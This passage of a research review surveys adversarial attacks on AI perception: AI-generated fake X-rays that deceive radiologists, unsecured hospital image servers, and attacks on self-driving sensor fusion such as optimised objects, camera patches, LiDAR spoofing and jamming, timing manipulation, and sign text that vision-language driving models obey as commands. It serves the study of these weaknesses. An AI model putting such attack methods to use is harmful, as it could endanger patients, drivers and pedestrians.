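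The 17 radiologists first rated the quality of 154 X-rays and gave diagnoses, without knowing that OpenAI's GPT-4o had generated half of the images. Seven noticed that some images were AI-generated, according to the study's abstract, reprinted in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. The widely reported figure of 41% is this share of radiologists, not the share of fakes they caught. Once they knew about the fakes, the radiologists classified 75% of the images correctly, compared with 50% expected from guessing, and individual scores ranged from 58% to 92%. On chest X-rays from RoentGen, a specialised medical generator, they scored 70%. Years of experience made no measurable difference to their scores.

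JUCM, an urgent-care medicine journal, reports that the radiologists' diagnoses were about 92% accurate on both real and fake images. For the fakes, this presumably means that the radiologists usually saw the condition the image was meant to show, which is what someone faking a fracture for an insurance claim would want.

Results from smaller tests are similar or worse. In Li, Xing and colleagues (2025), *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, a radiologist, a pathologist and a gastroenterologist each judged images from their own field, half of them synthetic, and were right 68.5% to 74.1% of the time. The images were only 256 pixels wide, which may have hidden flaws. In *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction*, two neuroradiologists labeled 19.3% of synthetic MRI images and 16.7% of real ones as synthetic, which is no better than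 chance.

An attacker inside a hospital would more likely edit a patient's own image than invent a new one, because an invented image might not match the patient's build or earlier scans. *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using two commercial generators, gpt-image-2 and gemini-3-pro-image-preview. The generators produced 1,280 chest X-rays, each showing one of four conditions, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. Half were made from a text description alone, and half from a text description and a real, normal X-ray.

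Four radiologists who reviewed these images mixed with 320 real ones caught 45.0% of the synthetic images and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real ones. They caught 56.1% of the images made from text alone but only 34.0% of those based on a real X-ray, and they often disagreed about whether an image in the second group was fake. When a fake that a radiologist had missed was shown next to a real X-ray of the same condition, radiologists picked out the fake about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In ordinary work, radiologists rarely have such a comparison or a reason to look for one.

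Wang and colleagues measured how real the fake images looked. They did not test a diagnostic model on the fakes or check that each one showed its intended disease correctly, so their results do not show how often the fakes would have led to a wrong diagnosis.

### When forgeries are rare

In the chest X-ray study, 80% of the images were synthetic, but in a hospital almost all would be genuine. This greatly changes what a radiologist's suspicion is worth. If p is the share of images that are forged, the share of flagged images that really are forgeries is

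0.45p / (0.45p + 0.076(1 − p))

Suppose that 100 out of 100,000 images are forged, a rate chosen only for illustration. Radiologists would catch 45 of the forgeries and also flag about 7,592 of the 99,900 genuine images. Only about 0.6% of the flagged images (45 of about 7,637) would be forgeries.

A flag would still raise the chance that an image was forged from 0.1% to 0.6%, but the hospital would have to investigate about 170 flagged images for every forgery it found. Radiologists in the study wrongly flagged one genuine image in 13. For half of their flags to be correct, that rate would have to fall to about one in 2,200 while they still caught 45% of the forgeries.

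Radiologists who rarely saw a forgery would probably become less suspicious, so they would raise fewer false alarms but also catch fewer forgeries. Ten of the 17 radiologists in the Tordjman study noticed no fakes when no one had warned them, although half of the images were fake. Wang and her co-authors therefore recommend tracking where each image came from, for instance with digital signatures, instead of relying on people to spot fakes.

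### What the readers were missing

The reader studies are small, with two to 17 readers each, and individual scores vary so widely that different readers could have produced quite different averages. The readers also had no medical history or earlier scans, except that each chest X-ray came with the patient's age, sex and main finding. With a full record, a radiologist might notice that a large tumour had appeared within weeks, or that a known one had vanished.

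Follow-up tests are more likely to expose a tumour added to a scan than one removed from it. A false tumour often leads to further tests, and a biopsy would probably find no cancer, but only after the patient had gone through a frightening wait and an unnecessary procedure. If an attacker removes a tumour from a patient's first scan, there may be no earlier image to compare it with, and a clean result gives the doctor little reason to order more tests.

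Most of the tests asked radiologists to spot fakes, which is not their usual job. Only the first CT-GAN trial and the first phase of the Tordjman study had them make diagnoses without knowing about the forgeries. Radiologists who are looking for fakes are likely to be more alert than usual, but those without patient records have less information. The detection rates could therefore be higher or lower than in a real hospital.

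### Access to hospital images

To use a forged scan, an attacker must get it into a patient's record. With a hospital's permission, Mirsky and colleagues tested whether an intruder in the radiology department could reach its CT scans. They scanned a medical dummy and intercepted the images on the internal network. The scanner sent one copy without encryption and another using an encryption protocol, but the second copy's contents were still readable. The hospital's software supplier, which had more than 2,000 installations, told the team that encrypting this traffic was "not common practice". According to the paper's abstract, the team also manipulated scans on the network, but the paper's account of the test describes only the interception. The test covered one hospital and is now more than seven years old.

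Attackers can reach some imaging systems over the internet, without entering a hospital. Yaben, Elzer and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Really My X-Ray?*, searched the internet for services that exchange medical images in the DICOM format. After removing decoys and other false results, which made up 39% of the apparent total, they found 3,979 services. None used encryption or required users to prove their identity before connecting, and at least 1,551 had known vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit remotely. About half showed no sign of maintenance over five months, and warning the owners led to only modest improvements.

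Brüggemann, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Healthcare Data Leaks and Security Flaws at Internet Scale*, independently found 1,780 DICOM services with authentication flaws in scans from October 2025. Their count is not directly comparable with that of Yaben and colleagues, because the teams scanned at different times and with different methods. Yaben and colleagues checked only whether each service would accept a connection and respond. They did not open patient records or try to change anything, so some services might have blocked an attempt to alter a scan.

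Both teams also ran decoy servers to see who was looking for such systems. Brüggemann and colleagues' server received 3,425 DICOM requests in nine months. About 87% only checked whether the server responded, and another 12% searched for records. Some requests came from companies that routinely map the internet, and others from sources the team could not identify. An attacker who wanted to alter a particular patient's scan would have no reason to visit a decoy, so these logs can't be used to estimate how often people attempt such attacks.

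## Experiments on fused camera, LiDAR and radar data

A radiologist can check a medical model's output, but in a vehicle the check is usually another sensor. A sticker changes the camera image but not the laser reflections, and a laser aimed at the LiDAR can create false points without making a car appear in the camera image. An attacker who reaches only one sensor should therefore fail if the system properly compares that sensor's data with data from the others. In most tests of this idea, researchers alter recorded driving data from one or more sensors, run a fusion model on it and count the errors. Some also use driving simulators.

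Nearly all the recordings come from two public collections. KITTI was recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany, with a forward-facing camera and a LiDAR. nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore with six cameras, a LiDAR and five radars.

### One object against two sensors

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, looked for a single object that neither sensor's network would detect. They changed only its shape, because a dent or bulge alters both the pixels in the image and the points where laser pulses land. Starting with 3D models of a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car, they used PGD to move the corners of each surface mesh a little at a time.

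Their targets were networks from Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems that use late fusion with hand-written rules. The team ignored the rules and minimised

camera confidence + LiDAR confidence + λ × surface roughness

averaged over many positions and angles. The last term keeps the object smooth enough to print. If neither network detects the object, no merging rule can bring it back, not even one that accepts a detection from either sensor.

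PGD needs a gradient that runs all the way from the networks' confidence back to the object's shape, and real sensors don't supply one. Cao and colleagues replaced them with simulated versions that do. A further obstacle was the LiDAR software, which divides space into cells and gives the network summaries such as the number of points in each cell. Sliding a point around inside a cell changes nothing, and pushing it over the boundary changes the count abruptly, so the gradient is either zero or undefined. The team replaced this yes-or-no membership with a smooth score. Along one axis, it is

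s = ½ − ½ tanh(μ(|u − c| − L/2))

where u is the point's coordinate, c is the centre of the cell, L is its width and μ sets the steepness. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, so s is close to 1 inside the cell, ½ at the boundary and close to 0 outside. Multiplying the scores for the three axes gives the point's membership of the cell, and adding up the memberships gives a smooth count. The steepness matters. Suppose a point lies 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1 cell widths from the centre of its cell. A score that faded evenly with distance would be only 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504, although the point is plainly inside. The steep curve gives almost exactly 1.

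The team inserted each object into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 metres ahead of the car, which is about the braking distance at 25 miles per hour. The systems detected the unaltered objects every time. An attack succeeded only if both the camera network and the LiDAR network missed the altered object. The success rate was 100% for the cone and the bench, and 91% to 97% for the toy car, depending on the pair of networks. The attack moved no corner of the mesh more than 2 centimetres along any axis. Random bumps of about the same average size made both networks miss the object only 8% of the time, so the optimised shape caused most of the misses. Toy cars built for one pair of networks also worked against other pairs about 75% of the time, but the study combined just two LiDAR networks with two camera networks, so many of these pairs shared a network.

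To check that the effect persists in a printed object, the team made a 75-centimetre cube and drove a LiDAR-equipped vehicle around it. The LiDAR network detected the cube in one of 108 frames, compared with 84 of 99 for an ordinary box of the same size. After losing access to the vehicle, they tested the two sensors together in the laboratory, using a small printed cone and a paper road. Both networks missed the altered cone at 18 of 20 positions, whereas the system had detected an ordinary cone at 19 of the 20.

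Finally, the team had Apollo drive towards each cone in a simulator at 30 km/h. It hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one in all 100. The runs differed only in small random variations, so they mostly repeat a single situation. Cao and colleagues also did not test networks that learn how to merge sensor data. They suggest that adding radar might make the attack harder, and physical trials have since tested a road object designed to fool all three sensors.

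### Patches that only the camera records

Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, attacked six jointly trained camera-LiDAR models by altering only the camera input, although these models get most of their accuracy from LiDAR. One of them, BEVFusion-PKU, has a mean average precision of 0.679 with both sensors, 0.649 with LiDAR alone and 0.227 with cameras alone.

But a sensor that adds little in ordinary driving can still do a lot of damage. In jointly trained fusion, nothing stops an extreme camera signal from outweighing intact LiDAR data. (BadFusion, the camera-triggered backdoor described earlier, takes the same route.)

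The team first used gradients to map which parts of the image each model was sensitive to. Two models were sensitive almost everywhere, including the empty road, and the other four were sensitive mainly where there were objects. The team then computed patches to place either on the road or on a target object. The table gives mean average precision for the road patch and the model's confidence in the target for the object patch.

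| Model | Precision, no patch | Precision, road patch | Confidence, no patch | Confidence, object patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFusion-PKU | 0.824 | 0.353 | 0.712 | 0.168 |
| BEVFusion-MIT | 0.886 | 0.553 | 0.714 | 0.219 |
| TransFusion | 0.758 | 0.759 | 0.655 | 0.070 |
| DeepInteraction | 0.807 | 0.808 | 0.658 | 0.110 |
| UVTR | 0.850 | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.189 |
| PointAugmenting | 0.724 | 0.716 | 0.734 | 0.177 |
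| BEVFormer (cameras only) | 0.519 | 0.514 | 0.955 | 0.095 |

The road patch sharply reduced the accuracy of both BEVFusion models. In BEVFusion-PKU, average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.990 to 0.242, although the patch was not on or in front of them. The patch did not affect the other four fusion models, but BEVFormer (last row), which has no LiDAR, resisted it equally well, so LiDAR may not be the reason those four were unaffected.

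The object patch worked on every model. On average, it cut the fusion models' confidence in the target by 79%, compared with 90% for BEVFormer, so the LiDAR seems to have helped only a little. Detection of other objects in the scene hardly changed. These figures measure lost confidence, and whether the system misses the target completely depends on its confidence cut-off.

Cheng and colleagues also photographed pedestrians with a printed patch on a closed road. They matched the pedestrians' positions to those in 30 nuScenes frames, then replaced the front-camera images with the photographs and kept the original LiDAR data. Average confidence fell from 0.672 to 0.217. This shows that the patch still works after being printed and photographed, but it is weaker evidence about fusion because the camera and LiDAR had recorded different people on different roads.

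### False LiDAR points that match the camera image

An attacker can add false points to a LiDAR's data by using a laser to imitate real reflections. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) began by testing this attack without regard to the camera. Fusion resisted the attack well because the camera image showed nothing where the false points were.

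They then exploited the fact that a box around a car in a camera image shows the car's direction but not its distance. Everything that could appear inside the box lies in a frustum, a pyramid that widens away from the lens. False points anywhere in a real car's frustum are consistent with the image, so an attacker can add them there without the camera data contradicting them. The system may then detect a false car in front of or behind the real one, or miss the real one. Some fusion designs allow only one 3D object for each box in the image, so the false car replaces the real one. A car 15 metres ahead might seem to be 40 metres ahead, which is more dangerous than a phantom that makes the vehicle brake.

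The frustum attack requires only the rough position of a real object and no knowledge of the model. Hallyburton and colleagues tested it on eight detectors, five of which combine camera and LiDAR, and found all eight significantly vulnerable. A random cluster of points worked about as well as a careful outline of a car. The tests covered more than 75 million attack scenarios, but KITTI has far fewer scenes, so most scenarios must be variations on the same ones. The team also sustained the attack over successive frames in a simulator running Apollo. Their project page, *frustum attack*, reports false detections and emergency braking.

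An attacker who knows the model can do better. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion Model in Autonomous Driving*, used gradients to place false points just above a car's roof and left the image unchanged. Adding 20 points hid 39 of 100 cars from MVX-Net, a model that attaches image features to LiDAR points, and adding 200 hid 99. They required every false point to lie on the path of a real laser beam, but added the points to stored data without firing a laser. Distant cars were easier to hide because fewer genuine points landed on them.

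The most direct way to beat a consistency check between camera and LiDAR should be to fake the evidence for both sensors at once. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (Khan and Hasan, 2026) simulated the results of such an attack, without building hardware, by pasting a picture of a car or pedestrian into the camera image and adding a matching cluster of LiDAR points at the same place. Across 400 KITTI scenes, the detector accepted 88% of the false cars and 83% of the false pedestrians, or 85.5% overall.

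Khan and Hasan conclude that an attack can defeat fusion by making the sensors agree, but their experiment doesn't establish this. Their detector is PointPillars, which Hallyburton and colleagues list as a LiDAR-only model. Khan and Hasan describe a version that also receives image features, but they report no test with the false points alone or with the picture in the wrong place, so the LiDAR points could account for the whole effect. The phantoms also came from a library of real KITTI cars and pedestrians, so the detector was largely doing what it was trained to do.

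### Sensors that are out of step

Fusion also depends on timing, since a camera image and a LiDAR scan show the same scene only if the sensors recorded them at the same moment. *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack called DejaVu, which changes this timing but not the sensor data. An intruder in the vehicle's internal network disturbs the shared clock, falsifies the time stamps or resends old data as new. The fusion software then pairs a current image with an outdated scan, or the reverse. Because the old data are genuine, a check for implausible content may miss the attack.

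Delaying the LiDAR by one frame cut MVX-Net's average precision for cars on KITTI from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100. The same delay cut BEVFusion's score on nuScenes from 88.8 to 30.5. Delaying the camera had much less effect. With the camera up to five frames late, MVX-Net's score never fell below 83.3, and BEVFusion's fell to 82.2.

A model that relies mainly on LiDAR can tolerate a delayed camera image because the image's features are still in the normal range. This is compatible with the results of Cheng and colleagues, who did great damage through the camera, because an optimised patch produces features far outside that range.

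The LiDAR figures probably overstate the danger. KITTI's LiDAR records about ten frames a second, and an object moving at 50 km/h relative to the sensor travels 1.4 metres between frames. If the model draws a box where a car was one frame earlier, the box may overlap the car's present position too little to count as correct, even though the system has detected the car in only slightly the wrong place. With BEVFusion, a delay of five frames did no more harm than a delay of one, although objects should have moved much further. Shahriar and colleagues don't explain this.

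Tracking showed the opposite pattern. A model that follows cars from frame to frame lost 73% of its tracking accuracy when the camera was three frames late, and it confused one car with another 78 times instead of 10. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced accuracy by only 1.4%, so the loss came from the mismatch between them.

Shahriar and colleagues then replayed old LiDAR data to Autoware in a simulator. In one run, the vehicle failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another, it braked for a vehicle that had already passed. The team gave no success rate for these demonstrations and did not try the attack on a real car.

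### Why camera attacks do more damage than radar attacks

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* tested two object detectors and three depth estimators on nuScenes against eight camera attacks and three radar attacks. The camera attacks were three kinds of ordinary blur, four kinds of motion blur and the distortion caused by an extra lens. Earlier work had produced motion blur by directing sound at a camera's stabiliser. The radar attacks falsified distances, removed points or added ghost points. None of the attacks used gradients, and each altered only one sensor.

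The table shows the change in each model's results at the highest setting of each of four attacks. The results are mean average precision for RADIANT and CRN, where lower is worse, and average depth error for the other models, where higher is worse. The paper gives two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the first.

| Model | Vertical motion blur | Radar distances wrong by 200% | 70% of radar points removed | 50% ghost points added |
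|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection) | −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN (detection) | −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA (depth) | +175% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave (depth) | +412% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN (depth) | +333% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

Even the mildest vertical blur lowered the detectors' precision by 14% and 20%. It raised depth error by 251% for Cam&mmWave, 104% for DORN and 48% for RC-PDA. The paper's text gives the increase as 251%, which applies only to Cam&mmWave.

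The paper attributes the gap to how the models use each sensor. A camera supplies a value for every pixel, while a radar returns relatively few points. The detectors typically propose objects from the image first and keep only the radar points that fit a proposal, so they discard many false points before fusion. They then give the remaining points a learned weight, which is low when the points seem unreliable. They don't filter camera features this way. Depth estimators use radar distances more directly, so false distances hurt them more than they hurt the detectors.

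This filtering also means the radar can't help the detector much when the camera fails. If a detector loses only 3% of its precision when 70% of the radar points disappear, the radar was contributing little, so these models are hard to fool through the radar largely because they don't rely on it.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because blur strength and the percentage of missing points have no common scale. The strong blurs degrade the whole front-camera image, while the radar attacks were crude. Ghost points placed in line with a real car, as in the frustum attack, might pass through the filter. The unattacked scores also differ between the two sets of tests (CRN's is 0.473 in one and 0.575 in the other), so only the relative changes are comparable. Still, these problems can't easily explain such a large difference in depth error.

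### What each attacker needs

| Attack | Knowledge of the model | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Altered object (Cao and colleagues) | Parameters and gradients | Can leave an object on a road recorded in advance |
| Camera patch (Cheng and colleagues) | Gradients | Can fix a patch to the road or the target |
| False points above a car (Yang and colleagues) | Parameters and gradients | Laser aimed at the moving vehicle |
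| Frustum attack (Hallyburton and colleagues) | None | Laser, and the rough position of a real object |
| Matching phantoms (Khan and Hasan) | None, but must estimate how the camera and LiDAR line up | Two synchronised devices near the road |
| DejaVu (Shahriar and colleagues) | Sensors and network layout | The vehicle's internal network |

Gradients are easy to obtain for Apollo and Autoware, which are open source. For a closed system, the attacker would have to buy or rent a vehicle and reverse-engineer it. Cao and colleagues note that others have shown that this is possible with Tesla's Autopilot. An attacker who uses an altered object or patch can leave before the vehicle arrives. Laser attacks require less knowledge but more skill to carry out, because the attacker must keep hitting a small sensor on a moving car.

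DejaVu differs from the other attacks because it requires an intruder who can already send false messages inside the vehicle. Such an intruder has beaten the vehicle's main defences and could probably do harm without any machine learning. The attack is still a useful warning that accurate sensors and a sound model are not enough if the software accepts every time stamp without checking it.

### Recorded scenes do not react

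In a recording, the car's route and speed are fixed. If an attack creates a false obstacle in one frame, the next frame still comes from a car that didn't brake. A car reacting to the false obstacle would slow down, which would change its view of the road, and the driver behind might brake too or run into it. The error could disappear within a few frames or lead to a worse one.

The same problem affects hiding attacks, because a later frame may reveal the object in time for the car to stop. Cao and colleagues partly addressed this by moving their cone between 5 and 35 metres from the car, and both networks still missed it more than 95% of the time. Most of the other experiments score each frame separately, so they can't show whether an error lasts long enough to matter.

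Simulators let the vehicle react, so the collisions in Apollo and Autoware are better evidence that an attack succeeds at the system level than any fall in average precision. But simulated camera and LiDAR data omit the effects of dirt, glare and vibration, which might spoil an attack. Other traffic also behaves as the simulator's designers expect, while a real driver might swerve or sound the horn.

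### Attacks that fusion does stop

The strongest evidence for fusion comes from attacks that corrupt one sensor without making its data consistent with the others. Some of the protection depends on which sensor the model relies on. MVX-Net's precision for cars barely changed when its camera was five frames late, because the LiDAR was still on time. The two camera-radar detectors lost at most 8% of their precision under the strongest radar attacks, because the cameras still worked. These models would be less safe if an attacker targeted the LiDAR in MVX-Net or the cameras in the other two.

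Experiments with simple LiDAR spoofing give the clearest evidence that comparing sensors helps. Hallyburton and colleagues found that false points placed close in front of a vehicle often fooled detectors that used LiDAR alone. Against some of the fusion models, the same kind of attack worked less than 1% of the time. The frustum attack gets around this protection, but only when the false points can be matched to a real object that the camera already detects, so it does not work on an empty road.

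## Physical experiments on roads and test tracks

An attacker on a road controls only an object, a light or a laser, and the sensor's optics and software change the resulting signal before it reaches the neural network. An attack that succeeds on stored images may therefore fail in traffic.

### Why a pattern can work in a file but not on a road

A pattern covers fewer pixels when the camera sees it from farther away or at a shallower angle. Suppose a poster 4 metres long lies flat on the road, and a camera films it from a height of 1.5 metres. When the near edge is 7 metres away, the poster fills about 4.3 degrees of the camera's vertical view. At 20 metres it fills only 0.7 degrees, and the fine detail merges. Sun and shade also change the colours, printers can't reproduce every colour on a screen, and the camera adjusts the exposure and compresses the image. A pattern computed for one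 image depends on precise pixel values, so any of these changes can make it fail.

Attackers deal with this by optimising the pattern over many conditions at once. The method, which Athalye and colleagues published in 2018, is called expectation over transformation. Let δ be the pattern, x a street scene and t a position in that scene. R(x, δ, t) is the image with the pattern in place, and y* is the false output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the δ with the highest total, over all scenes and positions, of

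log p(y* | R(x, δ, t))

where p is the probability the model gives to y*. The logarithm favours patterns that work fairly well everywhere. A pattern with a probability of 0.5 in each of two scenes scores −1.4 in total. One with 0.98 in the first scene and 0.02 in the second scores −3.9, although both average 0.5. Researchers can vary brightness, contrast and noise in the same way, but the method prepares the pattern only for conditions they thought to simulate.

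### Signs, posters and text

In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues used a similar method to design black and white stickers for a stop sign. A classifier misread the sign in about 85% of frames filmed from a moving car. In 2021, Sato and colleagues designed a road patch that looked like dirt and made the lane-centring software of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, steer the car out of its lane. They tested it mainly on recorded drives and in simulation.

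*Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes AdvRoad, a newer attack that creates false obstacles. The researchers trained a GAN to produce car-sized posters that look like ordinary road surface but cause a camera-based detector to report a vehicle. They first added posters digitally to 1,000 nuScenes frames, at two places in each, 7 to 10 metres from the car. They counted an attempt as successful if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre.

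Across six detectors, the success rate was 37% to 63%, compared with less than 2% when there was no poster. But a flat photograph of a real car also succeeded 6% to 45% of the time, so part of the problem is that these detectors can mistake a picture of a car for a car. The highest rate, 63%, depended on adapting the poster to each scene, and was 23% without that step.

The team then printed a poster and tested it with a real camera and a detector trained for that camera.

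| Condition | Attempts | False vehicle detected |
|---|---|---|
| Sunlit | 344 | 49.4% |
| Partly covered | 210 | 43.8% |
| Wrinkled | 256 | 40.2% |
| In shade | 276 | 28.3% |
| Indoors | 292 | 19.5% |

Wrinkles reduced the poster's effect less than poor light did. Overall, the detector reported a false vehicle in 500 of 1,378 attempts, or 36%. These rates don't show whether the false detections occurred in consecutive frames, which matters because, as Wang and colleagues point out, driving software is likely to dismiss an object that appears in only one or two frames. The results don't include the vehicle's speed or a comparison with a printed poster bearing a harmless pattern. The detector used no LiDAR data, which would have shown a flat road.

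Text on a sign can mislead a driving system built on a vision-language model, much as hidden instructions in a scan can mislead a medical one. In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano and colleagues tested signs with misleading instructions on models that controlled simulated vehicles and a small, real robotic vehicle, and the models often followed the instructions. The attack doesn't depend on a fragile pixel pattern, because the model reads the words correctly but treats them as a command. Anything that makes the sign easier to read, such as good light or a sharper camera, is therefore likely to help the attacker.

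### Erasing objects from LiDAR data

A LiDAR measures distance by timing echoes, so an error of 10 nanoseconds moves a point by 1.5 metres. To create a false object of a particular shape, an attacker must therefore time the false echoes very precisely.

Newer LiDARs use timing randomisation and fingerprinting to make spoofing harder. Timing randomisation varies the intervals between pulses, so the attacker can't predict when the next one will come. Fingerprinting gives the pulses a recognisable form, so the sensor can reject echoes that lack it. *Navigating Threats* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2024) compares nine LiDARs and shows that five of the six from 2019 to 2021 randomise their timing, while the three from 2016 and 2017 don't. Sato and colleagues (2024) studied both generations and found that these protections hinder attempts to inject a chosen shape, but that an attacker can still erase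 real objects from the data of newer sensors.

In the removal attack, the attacker sends pulses much more often than the LiDAR does, so nearly every measurement picks up false echoes and the point cloud turns into near-random noise (*Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation*, 2026). Randomising the LiDAR's timing gives little protection, because the attacker doesn't have to predict when it will fire. Fingerprinting should work better, because the attacker's pulses lack the right form. But in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) designed an adaptive version of the attack that can work even against sensors with fingerprinting.

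Earlier trials against moving vehicles had reached only about 5 km/h, because it is hard to keep a laser on a small moving target. Sato and colleagues built a system that tracks the LiDAR and aims automatically, and used it against a vehicle travelling at 60 km/h from as far as 110 metres away. At that speed, the removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time down to a distance of 20 metres. A car braking hard from 60 km/h needs about 20 metres to stop even if it reacts instantly, so it probably couldn't stop in time for an object it first detected at that distance.

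In a separate test on a private road at night, the team attacked a vehicle with the Autoware driving software. They kept its speed to 5 km/h to avoid damaging the facilities. This is closer to a system-level test, but the vehicle carried a 2017 LiDAR without timing randomisation. The experiments therefore don't show how the attack would affect a self-driving car with a newer sensor at normal speed.

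A point cloud full of noise also does not resemble one from an empty road, so driving software could in principle recognise the interference and stop. It couldn't recover the scene, because the false points are statistically indistinguishable from real ones.

### Two boards against three sensors

The altered traffic cone that Cao and colleagues designed in 2021 targeted cameras and LiDAR but not radar. In 2024, Zhu, Miao and colleagues used small flat boards to hide a car from all three sensors (*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*).

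Each sensor fails for a different reason. A smooth metal surface reflects radar waves to one side instead of back to the sensor. If it covers the parts of the car that reflect most strongly, the remaining echo falls below the threshold that separates objects from background noise. A printed pattern misleads the camera's network. The boards add laser reflections at places where extra points disrupt the LiDAR's network. The team found that the boards' position affected LiDAR detection far more than their size or angle, so they chose the positions first and then optimised the rest.

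The test car, a Lincoln MKZ, drove from 30 metres to 5 metres away from a target car, several times in each of two places. Two drones held the boards in position. In another test, the team disguised the boards as an advertisement and a roof sign on the target car. The table gives the share of frames in which each sensor's software detected the target.

| Test | Frames | LiDAR | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
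| Before the drone attack | 343 | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Boards on drones | 351 | 4% | 7% | 0% |
| Before the sign attack | 161 | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Boards as car signs | 138 | 6% | 1% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues counted the car as detected if any one of the sensors found it, the rule that makes hiding a car hardest. With the drones, the car still went undetected in 90% of frames. The software never detected it from more than 15 metres away, but did detect it 24% of the time between 5 and 10 metres. Varying the speed between 5 and 20 miles per hour (8 and 32 km/h) made little difference, as expected when the software analyses each frame separately.

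The test car did not react to the attack by itself, so the team estimated the consequences by feeding the detection results into Apollo's planning software. Without the boards, the car would have stopped 8 metres short of the target. With them, it would have hit the target in both places. A poster by Zhu and colleagues at the NDSS security conference describes the same trial.

The attacker in this study knows the whole perception system, chooses the road and calculates the boards' positions in advance. The attack still hid the car in about 90% of frames when the boards were 15 centimetres out of place, so placement did not have to be exact. The detectors were older designs, YOLO-v3 for the camera and PointPillars for the LiDAR. With a simpler LiDAR program that brakes for any cluster of points in the lane, the vehicle might have stopped for the boards themselves.

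An attacker may not always need to fool all three sensors. In simulated attacks, the team measured how much each sensor could change a fusion system's confidence in the target. One camera-radar system relied almost entirely on radar (99%), and BEVFusion relied mostly on LiDAR (81%). Only the late-fusion system relied on all three sensors about equally.

### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

A stereo camera estimates depth by finding the same detail in a left and a right image. If the detail shifts by d pixels between them, its distance is

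Z = fB/d

where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the lenses. With f = 1,000 and B = 0.3 metres, a shift of 30 pixels puts the object 10 metres away. But if its surface has a pattern that repeats every 10 pixels, shifts of 20 and 40 pixels match just as well. They would put the object at 15 metres or 7.5 metres.

Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used such patterns to attack two conventional matching algorithms, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial cameras. With one of the cameras, the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a widely used driving system. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots,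 UF research finds* (2026) describes how the team made part of a vehicle seem closer than it was by projecting a pattern onto its back. The team tested speeds of up to 40 km/h in the CARLA simulator, not on a road.

A repeated pattern alone does not always fool a stereo depth model. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a model placed a patch with a simple repeated pattern at 7.1 metres when it was 7 metres away. A likely reason is that the edges of a patch match in only one position, which helps the model infer the depth of the rest.

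Physical tests of stereo attacks also need a reliable measure of true distance. For *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation* (2025), researchers drove a ground robot towards printed patches and collected about 144 image pairs per test. The robot had no LiDAR, so they had to compare the models' estimates with depths calculated from the images themselves.

### Pulsed light and HDR cameras

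Many cameras use high dynamic range (HDR) processing to record bright and dark areas together. They take several exposures of different lengths in quick succession and merge them, on the assumption that the light stays constant. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, broke this assumption with a pulsed light that affected some exposures more than others. Depending on the camera, the merged image became too dark, too bright or low in contrast.

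The experiments used seven cameras indoors, with the pulsed light 2 metres away. A steady light and a randomly flashing one served as comparisons, to separate the effect of the pulses from ordinary glare. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of 1,299 frames were at least 80% darker under the attack than under the steady light. On a Wyze security camera, this happened in 34% of 172 frames, and all ten trials of the attack set off the camera's response to poor visibility. Neither comparison light set it off in ten trials each.

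The darkening was milder than these percentages suggest. On the Wyze camera, median brightness was 68.2 under the steady light and 9.0 under attack, but it was 11.2 with no added light, so the attack left the picture only slightly darker than the original dim scene. A camera that was not using HDR also lost at least half its brightness in 27% to 30% of frames, so HDR's merging of exposures can't explain all of the effect.

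The driving test used a comma 3X, a device that runs OpenPilot, in a parked vehicle with the light 3 metres away. The area around a traffic cone became much darker in 23% of frames. OpenPilot's screen showed neither the planned path nor the blocked-path signal that had appeared in the comparison trials. Domeke and colleagues don't claim to know which part of the software failed. In their simulations, the effect was small in daylight and weakened sharply beyond about 10 metres, so a moving car would probably pass through the affected area quickly.

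### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record heat instead of visible light, which helps them find pedestrians in darkness and fog. The sensor distinguishes thousands of levels of heat, which software compresses into 256 shades. If the shade rose evenly with temperature, a pedestrian 8 degrees warmer than the background would differ from it by about 68 shades in a scene ranging from 20 to 50 °C. If a hot object extended the range to 220 °C, the difference would shrink to about 10.

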